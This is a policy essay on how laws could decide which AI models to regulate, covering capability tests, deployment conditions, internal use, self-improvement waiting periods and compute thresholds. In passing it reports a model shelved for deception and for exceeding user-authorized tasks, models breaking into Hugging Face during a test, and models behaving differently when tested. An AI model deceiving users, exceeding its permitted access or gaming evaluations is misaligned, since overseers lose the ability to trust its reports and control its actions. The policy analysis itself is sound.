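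A test can prove that a model is able to do something dangerous, but it can't prove that the model is unable to, however many times the model fails. Models may also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested, which makes a reassuring result harder to trust. A company could therefore stay below a legal threshold by testing badly, so the law should specify the testers' effort as well as the score, including the number of attempts, the computing budget, the tools and whether testers remove the safeguards.

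### Acting before the answer is clear

In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* dealt with this uncertainty by letting the company release a model without the stricter "ASL-3" safeguards only if it could show that the model's capabilities were far enough below the threshold. Anthropic hadn't established that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, but it could no longer show that the model was far enough below it, so it applied the safeguards. These included classifiers (separate programs that block dangerous requests and answers) and better protection for the model's weights. Anthropic later found that the safeguards came at a reasonable cost. The International AI Safety Report describes several companies strengthening safeguards in 2025 because of the same uncertainty.

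OpenAI faced a similar question about cyberattacks in August 2026, while it was still developing Astra. On August 6, after expert assessments and a few days of internal evaluations, the company concluded that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level, and it published this conclusion the next day (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). It also paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent.

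On September 1, after more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model met the Critical threshold, a rating the company had never given before. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that in expert-led tests, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a browser and in the core of an operating system, and built working attacks on them. This is much better evidence than its score of 100% on ExploitBench, a hacking benchmark, because the flaws were real and nobody has to assume that the test resembles the world. But OpenAI took 25 days to resolve its doubt, and if its policy had required proof before it acted, it would have had to delay its precautions until then.

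A statute could copy this by imposing duties whenever a developer can't rule a capability out. That would probably work well for security and monitoring but badly for a ban, because the list of capabilities developers can't rule out keeps growing. Anthropic (2026) reported in February that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed the company's threshold for AI research, but that confidently ruling out a crossing was getting harder and took more subjective judgment than the company would like.

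Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act. But a company that isn't sure whether its own model is dangerous has a weak case for asking others to act. The evidence is unlikely to produce agreement by itself, which is a reason for a law to specify in advance who decides.

### A capable model that behaves badly

In late September 2026, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had not met the company's standards in alignment tests. The Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within the tasks users had authorized.

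This decision was about conduct, whereas Anthropic's in 2025 was about capability. A capability test measures whether a model can do something when someone is trying to get it to, while an alignment test measures what the model does when given a job and some limits. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the earlier model, puts the two kinds of test in separate chapters. The alignment chapter covers, among other things, whether the model obeys restrictions, deceives users about its coding work, or exploits a planted trap during difficult hacking problems.

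OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra even though it had reached the highest capability level for cyberattacks, then shelved its successor, GPT-6.1, over its conduct. A law based only on capability would have provided no reason to treat GPT-6.1 more strictly than Astra. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) had already concluded in August that the company needed an approach that went beyond its current Preparedness Framework, and said that it would now require stronger evidence of aligned behavior throughout training. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* listed alignment testing among the safeguards for internal deployment, before any public release.

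Conduct is at least as hard to measure as capability. If a model behaves well in 3,000 test runs, testers can be 95% confident that it misbehaves in fewer than 1 in 1,000 similar runs. But a model that does a million jobs a day could still misbehave nearly 1,000 times a day, even if every job resembled the tests. OpenAI warns in the Astra system card that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings. According to InfoQ, the card also reports a substantial decline in how well people can monitor the model's reasoning, which would make bad conduct harder to catch.

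### Attackers, safeguards and defenders

A capability threshold applies to a model in the same way no matter how many people want to misuse it. Suppose 20 groups a year try to make a dangerous pathogen, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success without AI. A model that helps all of them can multiply each group's chance by five.

| Situation | Yearly chance of an attack without the model | With the model |
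| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 groups try, and the model helps them all | 0.2% | 1% |
| 2 groups try, and the model helps them both | 0.02% | 0.1% |
| 20 groups try, and safeguards deny help to 18 of them | 0.2% | 0.28% |

The model would get the same score on a capability test in all three rows, although the risk it adds varies tenfold.

Assessing a model without its safeguards is sometimes right, and the 2023 order did so deliberately. A thief who steals a model's weights can remove many of its safeguards, so a duty to protect the weights should depend on what the model can do without safeguards. But a decision about whether to offer the model to paying customers should take safeguards into account, because those customers will encounter them.

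Harm also depends on defenders. If software companies use a model to find and fix their flaws before attackers get access to it, the same hacking ability does much less damage. OpenAI's Critical threshold partly accounts for this because it refers to well-defended targets, so a given model might fall back below it as defenses improve. Biological thresholds usually have no such adjustment, so a new vaccine or better screening of DNA orders would leave a model's status unchanged.

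### Dangers that nobody tested for

Testers find only the capabilities they look for, and companies look for different things. Anthropic's policy has no separate threshold for cyberattacks, despite the alarm over its Mythos model. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in 2025, while Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation later that year. EU rules require developers to assess harmful manipulation, and OpenAI's framework for legal compliance covers it, so a law can bring back the assessment of a danger that a company has left out. But legislators also struggle to cover dangers that nobody has thought of.

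Testing one model at a time also misses what several can do together. Kasirzadeh warns that attackers might combine models that each passed their tests, and that tools added after release can make a model more dangerous than it was when it was tested. *Frontier AI Auditing* argues that even rigorous tests of a model aren't enough, because risk also comes from a company's security and how it makes decisions. It adds that outsiders rarely learn the exact conditions of a test or whether the company softened or withheld bad results. Independent testers need access to the model to find out, and foreign inspectors would have even more trouble getting that access.

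### A model has to exist before anyone can test it

OpenAI discovered that Astra could hack after building it. Once the model existed, a thief could have stolen it, and OpenAI had to guard against harm from its own test environment as well as from outsiders.

Developers can reduce this delay by testing during training. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, called for new tests whenever training compute had grown fourfold, with a safety buffer so that a model would reach the warning threshold well before it became dangerous. In 2024 the company dropped the specified sixfold buffer because evaluation methods weren't good enough to predict confidently how large it should be. OpenAI took a similar approach in August 2026, holding back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) while it studied smaller ones. But small runs are a good guide to large ones only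 if dangerous abilities and habits develop fairly smoothly as training grows.

A capability test can come in time to stop a release, and sometimes to stop a training run. But governments can't use one to decide which companies should secure their data centers before training starts, because there is no model to test at that point.

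## Can the way a model is used or released serve as the trigger?

Capability tests don't measure who can use a model or for what. Governor Newsom raised a similar objection to compute thresholds when he vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million, and expensive modified versions of them. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) complained that the bill did not take into account whether a system was "deployed in high-risk environments", made critical decisions or used sensitive data. A large model would have faced strict standards even for the most basic functions, while a small, specialized model that was equally dangerous might have faced none.

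In his message, Newsom agreed with the bill's author that California must not wait for a major catastrophe before it acts. But SB 53, which he signed a year later, used the same figure of 10^26 operations and had no test for whether a model would be used in a high-risk setting.

### Why general-purpose models are hard to regulate by use

Wang, Barocas and colleagues (2025) recommend in *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* that laws target uses and their effects, and rely on technical proxies only sparingly. This approach works well for older predictive systems, which each do one job. If a company sells software that ranks job applicants, a regulator knows what to test it on and what could go wrong.

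The same general-purpose model can write children's stories, draft legal documents and fix code, and each use has its own dangers. Wang and colleagues point out that these uses have little in common except the model's technical properties, such as its size and computing power. Regulators who want one rule for all of them therefore base it on those properties, and the resulting rules are "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". Wang and colleagues would regulate the applications instead.

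A trigger based on how a model is used would leave a gap for catastrophic risk. If the group in the pathogen example used an ordinary chat service at home, no list of high-risk settings, such as hospitals or power grids, would cover that use. Some dangers arise before a model has any customers, as when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test. The European Union's AI Act bans some uses of AI and regulates others as "high-risk", but legislators added separate rules for the most advanced general-purpose models.

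Newsom's objection is stronger for accidents. A model that operates a dam's gates can drown people by making a mistake, but the same model can't if it only writes the dam's newsletter.

### Five conditions a law could name

A law doesn't have to list every use of a model. It could instead name some condition of its deployment.

| Condition | What it indicates | Known beforehand? | Reversible? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
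| Number of users | How many people could misuse the model or be influenced by it | No, though the developer can forecast it | Mostly, by closing accounts |
| Release of the weights | That the developer no longer controls who uses the model | Yes | No |
| Access to tools and networks | What the model can do without a person carrying out each step | Partly, because customers can add tools later | The access is, but the model's past actions may not be |
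| Use inside the developer | Danger to the company's own systems, and help in building the next model | Yes, but only to the developer | The use is, but the company keeps what the model produced |
| Computing spent running the model | How hard it works on a task, or how many copies are running | Only if someone sets a limit | The spending can stop, but the results remain |

The EU already uses the first condition. Annex XIII of the AI Act lists criteria that the European Commission must consider when deciding whether a model poses systemic risk. They include the number of registered end users and the model's impact on the EU market, which the act presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access. A recital in *AI Act Documents*, an online copy of the law, adds that thresholds could take into account how a company will market the model or how many people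 it may affect.

In *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, a study for the Commission's research service, Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) examine what a large number of users indicates about risk. Their main concern is bias. A slight political slant hardly matters in one conversation but may shift public opinion when repeated across millions, even if the model is far from the frontier. They think that such harms are almost certainly happening already but that "reach alone does not plausibly cause catastrophes".

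User numbers have some bearing on deliberate misuse. If one person in 10 million wants to build a biological weapon, a service with 500 million users has about 50 such users, while a service with 1 million probably has none. But attackers choose which model to use, and they might choose a specialized biology model with 2,000 users, so a small number of users isn't very reassuring.

The count also comes late. Röttger and colleagues propose that large providers report their user numbers every month, but a dangerous model could be available for weeks before the first report. The developer can still withdraw access at that point if it controls the computers the model runs on. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to cut off all foreign nationals from its two most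 recent frontier models, which the company could do only because it had that control.

Nobody can enforce an order like that after a developer publishes the weights. *Beyond Training* notes that fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of data) can remove the safeguards inside a model. An online platform's controls may still work after fine-tuning, but they don't apply to someone who runs the model on a home computer. Release of the weights is therefore the best of the five triggers for a duty to test the model beforehand. The developer chooses the date, outsiders can see that the release has happened, and it can't be undone. But a release doesn't indicate whether the model is dangerous, and many openly available models aren't. A thief can also circulate the weights without the developer ever deciding to release them.

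Access to tools is harder to determine. A model with modest abilities can become a powerful agent when someone gives it tools and a memory and lets it work in a loop. That person is often a customer, so the developer's description of the model at launch may soon be wrong. Even the developer may be mistaken about what a model can access, as OpenAI was before the Hugging Face breach.

### Computing spent running a model

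Longer reasoning and repeated attempts raise a model's test scores, and they can also substitute for training. *Beyond Training* gives the example of an ability that a model answering in a single pass would need 10^26 training operations to gain. A model trained with 10^24 operations, or 1% as many, might have the same ability if given enough computing power when it is used.

Lawmakers could respond by setting a threshold for the computing used to run models, but a company's total mostly reflects how popular its service is. Suppose customers make 100 million ordinary requests a day and each uses 1,000 tokens, for a total of 100 billion tokens. A simulated cyberattack that used the full 100 million tokens allowed in the UK AI Security Institute's testing would add only 0.1%, too little for a regulator to notice in the total.

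A limit for each customer would be more informative, but an attacker could divide the work among 50 accounts. To prevent this, the provider would have to check who its customers are and watch what they do, which intrudes on privacy much more than counting the operations in a training run. *Beyond Training* rates 20 ways to monitor, verify or control the running of models and finds that 15 already have a technical basis in commercial products. None is adequate against a capable government that runs the model itself.

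### When the strongest model isn't on the market

Many product safety laws apply when a company places a product on the market. This usually works, because a toy can't choke a child while it's still in the factory. But an AI model can be useful, and dangerous, as soon as its developer's own staff start using it.

The commentary *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025, revised May 2026) gives several examples of models that developers used before releasing them. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before release. Anthropic used versions of Claude Opus 4.7 substantially before deploying it, and its staff used Opus 4.6 more and more widely during the later stages of training. A company may also keep a model to itself permanently.

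Pistillo considers it an open question whether the EU's act covers such use. One argument that it does is that the act applies to companies that put AI systems into service, as well as to those that place them on the market. Another is that it can apply when people in the EU use a system's output. But the act exempts models and systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development, as well as research, testing and development before a product reaches the market. A company that used its best model only to design the next one would have a good chance of fitting these exemptions, although that is the internal use that worries many safety researchers most.

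The worry is that AI will speed up its own development until people can no longer understand or control the results. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI models, found Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. It also reports that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models and delayed the full internal use of one. Pausing releases protects the public from misuse, but if a law's duties begin at release, it also postpones those duties, while the developer may go on using the model.

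American legislators have partly closed this gap. The FRONTIER Act, the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, defines "deploy" as making a model available to third parties, other than those who mainly help to develop or evaluate it. A model that stays inside the company therefore never triggers the public report due on deployment. But the bill copies SB 53's requirement that large developers send the government a summary of risks from internal use, normally every three months. The licensed evaluators would also have to assess the largest developers' internal use.

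Three months between summaries is a long time if AI can nearly double the speed of research. A developer that started using a new model the day after sending its summary could spend almost three months building a successor with it before the government received the next summary.

### A waiting period before a model helps build the next

In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation with a trigger aimed at this use. It includes a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models, which then do the same. Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, describes the limit as a waiting period before a developer can use a significantly more capable frontier model to improve the next one. Amodei suggested a wait of 60 to 90 days. Developers would also have to assess a frontier model's risks when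 they start training it or using it internally, instead of only at release.

Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait of 14 days, which The Straits Times attributes partly to pressure from competition and investors. During that time, the company won't use the new model for research that makes future models more capable, but can use it for safety and security. Amodei described the company's voluntary steps as experiments and said the wait might get longer.

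To see what difference the length makes, suppose a developer finishes a new frontier model every 180 days.

| Time between models | Share of that time lost to a 14-day wait | Share lost to a 90-day wait |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 180 days | 8% | 50% |
| 60 days | 23% | 100% |

If AI's help cut the interval between models to 60 days, a 90-day wait would prevent each model from contributing to its immediate successor. Older models could still help, but the wait would break the fastest form of the feedback loop. A fixed wait therefore becomes stricter as progress speeds up, without an amendment to the law.

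The wait also lets the company change its mind before the new model has influenced a successor. But an outsider would struggle to check compliance. For example, if a model finds a bug in the company's training software, fixing it may both improve security and speed up training. A regulator would need somebody inside the company to judge such cases, and Amodei's outline does include embedded evaluators. The regulator would also need a test for "significantly more capable", because otherwise a developer could make a series of small improvements and argue that none of them was significant.

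### The FRONTIER Act's "substantial modification"

A model can become more dangerous after release even if its developer doesn't retrain it. The FRONTIER Act addresses this by defining a "substantial modification" as a significant change in how a developer deploys a frontier model, if the change makes an assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. Its examples are allowing a new kind of fine-tuning, releasing the weights and adding a new feature. After such a change, the developer must publish a new report on the model, including the results of any catastrophic risk assessment under the developer's own safety framework.

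Suppose a developer releases a model that can only answer questions, then gives it a web browser and the ability to run code. The weights and training compute stay the same, so neither a compute threshold nor the model's original test results would reflect the change, but the bill's definition probably would.

It would miss other changes, though. The number of users can rise from 1 million to 100 million without the developer changing anything. A customer can change how the model works in practice by connecting it to laboratory equipment, but the reporting duty falls on the developer. And because the bill's definition of deployment covers only third parties, giving an internal model control of the company's own training cluster doesn't seem to count.

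The wording is also somewhat circular, because a change qualifies only if it makes a risk assessment necessary. The bill gives the Commerce Department 180 days to write criteria for deciding when that is. The department might also have to resolve an inconsistency in the drafting. The bill counts the computing used for any "substantial modification" toward a model's 10^26 operations, as though the term meant further training, but its definition refers only to deployment.

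Timing is a bigger problem for the release of weights. The developer can publish its report when it makes the change. This is acceptable for a new feature, which the developer can switch off the next day if the report alarms somebody. Released weights can't be recalled, so the report would have to come weeks before the release to give anyone a chance to object.

### Why deployment conditions seldom work alone

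*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* concludes that the context of deployment usually doesn't reveal enough about risk to define a regulated model by itself, but can indicate what kind of risk to expect. A model that only the military uses raises different concerns from one that anybody can use. In both cases, the regulator still has to know what the model can do, because a weak model poses little risk of mass casualties even with open weights, web access and a billion users.

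Legislators have mostly avoided making a model's use or release the only trigger. The FRONTIER Act's "substantial modification" applies only to models that have already passed 10^26 operations. In the EU, user numbers are one of several criteria for covering models that the presumption based on computing power might miss. Amodei's waiting period depends on internal use, but only of a model that is significantly more capable.

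The way a model is used can be a sufficient trigger when nearly all the danger comes from the setting. A ban on letting any AI model launch nuclear weapons wouldn't need a test score or a count of operations, because a weak model might be more dangerous in that role than a strong one.

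## What is lost in moving from capability to computing power?

A developer can estimate training compute before there is a model to test or steal, so a law based on compute can require the developer to secure its data center in time. But a count of operations doesn't directly measure what the model will be able to do, let alone how dangerous it will be.

### Counting to 10^26

For the common kind of language model, a rule of thumb gives the total:

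training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the model) and D is the number of tokens the model reads during training. For each token, making a prediction takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many operations, which brings the total to about six per parameter per token.

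Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

This is almost four times the EU's threshold of 10^25 but only 38% of California's 10^26. To reach 10^26 with the same model, Meta would have needed about 41 trillion tokens.

A developer can also count operations from the hardware. The EU's method multiplies the number of chips by how long they run, their top speed, and the share of that speed they achieve. Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that one Nvidia A100 chip at full speed performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. A run of 10^26 operations would take about 530,000 chip-weeks at full speed, or 1.3 million if the chips averaged 40% of it.

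Whether a model near the threshold crosses it can depend on what computing the developer counts. *Thomson* (2026), a technical paper on a family of language models, uses the EU's method and includes 32 extra chips that graded the model's answers during each stage of reinforcement learning. A developer that left out those chips would report a lower total for the same model.

### Why regulators like the number

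Heim and Koessler argue that compute is currently the best way to pick out general-purpose models that deserve a closer look. It is a single number that costs little to calculate, and a computing provider can check a customer's usage without seeing the model. A high threshold also spares students and most startups, because reaching it is expensive. At an optimistic 2024 rental price, Heim and Koessler estimate that 10^25 operations cost about $7 million and 10^26 about $70 million.

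Outsiders who have only public information estimate compute much less accurately. When a developer publishes too little, Epoch AI estimates a model's compute from its benchmark scores, and these estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. In mid-2025, Epoch listed Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26 but thought the true figure was probably between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26. Outsiders couldn't tell from that range whether the model had crossed California's threshold. Epoch also believed that 22 models were under the EU's threshold but couldn't confidently rule out that they had crossed it.

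### A proxy for a proxy

Training reduces a language model's loss, its error in predicting the next token, and scaling laws describe how loss falls as compute grows. Lower loss tends to bring greater capability, which tends to bring greater risk. Heim and Koessler accept that none of these correlations is perfect and call compute a "very crude proxy for risk".

The link between compute and loss is the strongest. Hooker (2024) points out in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that researchers have shown scaling laws to hold only for loss. The ability to write code has improved fairly predictably across ten orders of magnitude of compute, but other abilities have improved erratically. The link between capability and risk is weaker still, because risk also depends on attackers, defenders and safeguards. A compute threshold treats two models trained with the same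 amount of compute alike, even if only one has been trained to refuse dangerous requests.

A simple linear example shows how much information two imperfect links can lose. Scale compute, capability and risk so that each has an average of zero and a standard deviation of one, and suppose that

capability = 0.8 × compute + other influences

risk = 0.6 × capability + other influences

Compute then has a correlation of 0.8 with capability, and capability has a correlation of 0.6 with risk, so the correlation between compute and risk is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that one quantity explains in another. Compute therefore explains about 23% of the variation in risk (0.48² ≈ 0.23), compared with 36% for capability.

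In this example, most of the loss comes from measuring capability instead of risk, which leaves 64% of the variation unexplained. Measuring compute instead of capability raises this to 77%.

If compute, capability and risk all follow bell curves, a threshold that covers the tenth of models with the most compute would include about 31% of the riskiest tenth. Covering the most capable tenth instead would include about 39%, and picking a tenth of models at random would include 10%.

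The example assumes that the relationships are linear, that compute affects risk only through capability, and that the other influences on each quantity are unrelated to compute. The last assumption is probably false. Companies that can afford the largest runs may have better safeguards, which would lower the correlation, or more users, which could raise it. The values 0.8 and 0.6 are invented, because nobody has measured catastrophic risk well enough to calculate them.

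The correlation between compute and capability also depends on which models are included. Across everything from student projects to frontier models, compute varies by many orders of magnitude and probably predicts capability well. Among models trained with close to 10^26 operations, compute varies much less, so differences in data and training methods matter more. A compute threshold is therefore much better for excluding student projects than for identifying the more dangerous of two frontier models.

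### Missing more dangerous models

The relationship between compute and capability also changes over time, mainly because developers learn to reach the same capability with less compute. The Reason Foundation's figure, a doubling of efficiency every 16 months, is fairly cautious. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance had been halving about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months.

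Under these estimates, a model that needs 10^26 operations today would, in four years, need an eighth as many at the slower rate and a sixty-fourth as many, or 1.6 × 10^24, at the faster one. It would fall below California's threshold in both cases, and would exceed the EU's only at the slower rate.

Hooker gives examples of small models catching up with larger ones. On one public leaderboard, the best scores from models with up to 13 billion parameters roughly doubled in two years, from about 39% to 77%. Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. But a model's parameter count doesn't measure the compute used to train it. Falcon's developers trained it on 3.5 trillion tokens, which took about 3.8 × 10^24 operations, while Epoch estimates that Llama 3 8B used 7.2 × 10^23. Falcon was more than 22 times as large but used only about five times as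 much compute, so the example is weaker evidence against compute thresholds than it looks.

Developers have also moved computing power to other stages. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training, the first and largest stage, because fine-tuning usually added around 1%, and no more than about 14% in nearly every case they knew of. That advice is now outdated, as reinforcement learning and the computing used to run a model have both become relatively more important. *Frontier AI Auditing* uses pre-training compute as its example of a proxy going wrong for this reason.

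Suppose a developer uses 6 × 10^25 operations for pre-training. If reinforcement learning adds 1%, the total is still far below the threshold of 10^26. If reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pre-training, the total is 1.2 × 10^26, and the model crosses the threshold only if the law counts both stages, as California's SB 53 does.

No such fix exists for the computing spent on running models. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) cites a report that running models used about four times as much computing as training them. It suggests a combined measure, a weighted sum of the logarithms of the two amounts. With equal weights, a model with a tenth of the training compute would get the same score if it used ten times as much computing per task.

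The substitution has limits. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) notes that a model at the level of GPT-4 might make little use of 100,000 times more computing power when it runs, because performance reaches plateaus that take researchers a long time to overcome. The paper still describes the substitution as a big challenge for compute thresholds. A measure that combined the computing power used to train and run a model would also depend on how each customer uses it, so the developer couldn't calculate the total before training.

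### Catching more ordinary models

A fixed threshold also covers more models as training runs grow. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The largest run in its summary is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. If the trend continued for two years after that run, the largest model would use 25 times as much compute, and a model trained with exactly 10^26 operations would use less than 1% of that amount.

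In May 2025, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected how many notable models would pass 10^26.

| By the start of | Conservative scenario | Median | Aggressive scenario |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2027 | about 10 | about 30 | about 80 |
| 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

The number of models known to exceed the threshold has grown more slowly than the median projection, which was about ten by 2026. According to CSIS, Epoch was tracking only three in May of that year. One possible reason is that developers now disclose too little. Epoch couldn't estimate the compute of OpenAI's o1 and o3 from their scores, because these models do so much of their computation while running. If limited disclosure is the reason, SB 53 may already cover several models that nobody outside the companies can identify. Another possible reason is that developers have put more of their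 computing into uses other than pre-training.

Heim and Koessler think it isn't obvious which way a threshold should move over time. Greater efficiency is a reason to lower it, while cheaper computing and evidence that covered models are harmless are reasons to raise it. Both kinds of error can also grow at the same time.

### How ordinary computers overtook the supercomputer limits

The US export controls on supercomputers had the same problem. They measured speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) and required a license above a set limit. For civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia, the limit was 7,000 MTOPS in 1996. According to the Arms Control Association, it rose to 12,300 in 1999, when a desktop computer with a Pentium III chip managed about 1,300 and Intel expected to release chips capable of more than 5,000 the following year. Businesses were about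 to buy machines with several such chips, which would have exceeded the old limits.

The limit rose to 28,000 in August 2000. In January 2002 the President announced another increase, from 85,000 to 190,000, according to *Export Controls* (2002) by GAO, Congress's audit office. The limit had risen 27-fold in six years. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) reports that most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS by 2004, so an ordinary office computer could have needed a license under the 1996 rules.

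The main problem remained after the limit was raised. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) called the system ineffective because buyers could link many unrestricted computers into a cluster. Clusters of readily available parts had reached 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit at the time. Government and industry experts also told GAO that MTOPS was an outdated and invalid measure. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) replaced MTOPS more than five years later.

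GAO also found that the President's reports to Congress hadn't explained how specific military uses at the new limits would affect national security. The reports dealt mostly with which computers were available abroad. Officials were adjusting the limit to the market, and it had lost much of its connection to the weapons it was meant to stop other countries from building. That connection had never been simple. McLoughlin and Fergusson note that the designers of the first atomic weapons used slide rules, and that simulating a nuclear explosion requires secret data from real tests as well as a fast computer.

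Compute thresholds for AI avoid the clustering problem because they count all the operations in a training run, however many machines share the work. Mistakes also do less harm. An export limit that was too low lost American companies sales, while covering a model unnecessarily under SB 53 mostly means some paperwork for its developer. But AI developers can do something similar to clustering by combining several models. Hooker notes that the rules don't specify whether the compute of all the models in such a system counts toward the threshold.

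### Hooker and her critics

Hooker's July 2024 essay is the best-known attack on compute thresholds. Hooker, who then headed the research lab at the AI developer Cohere, called the existing thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She argued that no government had justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over other numbers, and that researchers were bad at predicting which abilities would appear at which scale. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a summary for policymakers, adds that thresholds work for low birth weight and for aircraft near obstacles because those measures have a clear, well-documented relationship with harm.

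The special threshold for biology in President Biden's 2023 order shows how arbitrary the figures can be. It was set at 10^23 operations for models trained primarily on biological data. Hooker reports that one model already exceeded it sixfold without seeming clearly more dangerous than earlier ones. A developer could also avoid the threshold by keeping biological data below half of the training data.

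Heim and Koessler concede many of these weaknesses but say that Hooker's paper lacks nuance about what the thresholds are for. They think crude measures should trigger light duties, such as notifying the government and testing the model, and better measures should determine which safeguards a model needs. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) similarly argues that if a registration threshold is wrong, some companies do more paperwork than regulators intended, but the government can see who is building frontier models. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* adds that testing every new model for dangerous capabilities would ruin many startups.

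The two sides disagree less about the facts than about what crossing the compute threshold should trigger. Hooker's evidence is a strong argument against banning a model because of its compute, but a much weaker one against requiring its developer to test it. Her evidence about small models still counts against a testing requirement, because a dangerous model below the threshold would not have to be tested.

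Hooker would replace the fixed number with one that adjusts automatically. Each year, regulators would examine the top 5% to 10% of models on an index that combined compute with other measures. This would keep the number of models manageable and avoid constant amendments. But a developer couldn't know before training how its model would rank against models that others hadn't finished. The share is also arbitrary. If developers released 1,000 models in a year, the top 5% would be 50 models. If they released another 1,000 trivial ones, regulators would have to examine 100, although the danger hadn't increased.

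Events since 2024 have supported each side on different points. Hooker was right that run-time computing would weaken the thresholds, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) repeats her criticism. Her complaint that no deployed model met the American threshold is out of date. In California's 2025 expert report, Bommasani and colleagues came closer to Heim and Koessler. They found compute the most attractive of the thresholds based on a model's cost, but thought it would usually work best combined with other measures. The duties that SB 53 attached to its compute threshold later that year were mostly about disclosure.

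*Frontier AI Auditing* instead defines a frontier model as one whose performance on a broad set of tests is no more than a year behind the best. This definition keeps up with progress automatically, but it can't apply before a model is trained. The paper also suggests letting technically knowledgeable regulators exempt models quickly, which would reduce the burden of covering harmless models but wouldn't help with dangerous ones that the threshold misses.

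### Goodhart's law

Under Goodhart's law, a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* warns that definitions with several layers of proxies are especially likely to drift from their purpose as a result. Before 2023, developers had no legal reason to care whether a training run used more or less than 10^26 operations. Once legal duties depend on that threshold, some developers may aim for a total just below it, or get similar abilities by fine-tuning or distilling a model someone else trained, making compute a worse guide to capability.

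Heim and Koessler reply that compute is hard to game. A company can train a model to score badly on a particular test without making it much less capable, but if it uses less compute with the same methods, it gets a weaker model. This is a good answer for large reductions in compute, but not for small ones close to the threshold. If loss falls by 11% for every tenfold increase in compute, roughly as in some early scaling laws, a developer that stopped at 9 × 10^25 instead of 10^26 would increase its loss by only about half a percent. It would avoid all the duties that apply at the threshold while having a nearly identical model.

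Companies have more reason to stay below a compute threshold when the duties above it cost more. A developer spending $70 million on a training run has little reason to change its plans to avoid a $500,000 transparency report. If the law instead required $50 million of security, the developer would be tempted to stay below the threshold. A company competing to build the world's best model would probably still cross it, because its rivals may be using several times as much compute. Avoidance is therefore most likely among developers slightly behind the frontier, who can use a little less compute without losing their competitive position.

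A legal threshold based on compute can also make compute a worse measure of capability, even if no one cheats. If crossing the threshold is expensive, developers have another reason to look for methods that need less compute. Each improvement allows more capable models below the threshold, even if its inventors only wanted to save money.

### Revenue and spending

Legislators have also used money as a trigger, either for a single training run or for the whole company.

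| Measure | When the company knows it | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training compute | Before training | Misses models that need less compute |
| Cost of one training run | Before training, at an assumed price | Misses larger and larger runs as chips get cheaper |
| Yearly spending on AI research | When it sets its budget | Includes companies whose research is harmless |
| Revenue | After the year ends | Misses well-funded companies with little to sell |

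The May 2024 version of SB 1047 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and also models likely to perform as well as a 2024 model of that size. The second test would have covered models that reached this performance with less compute. The final version dropped that test and required a model to cost more than $100 million as well as exceed the compute threshold. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* observes that this shifted the bill's priority from not missing dangerous models to not covering cheap ones. A state agency could have updated the compute threshold, but only legislators could have changed the $100 million figure.

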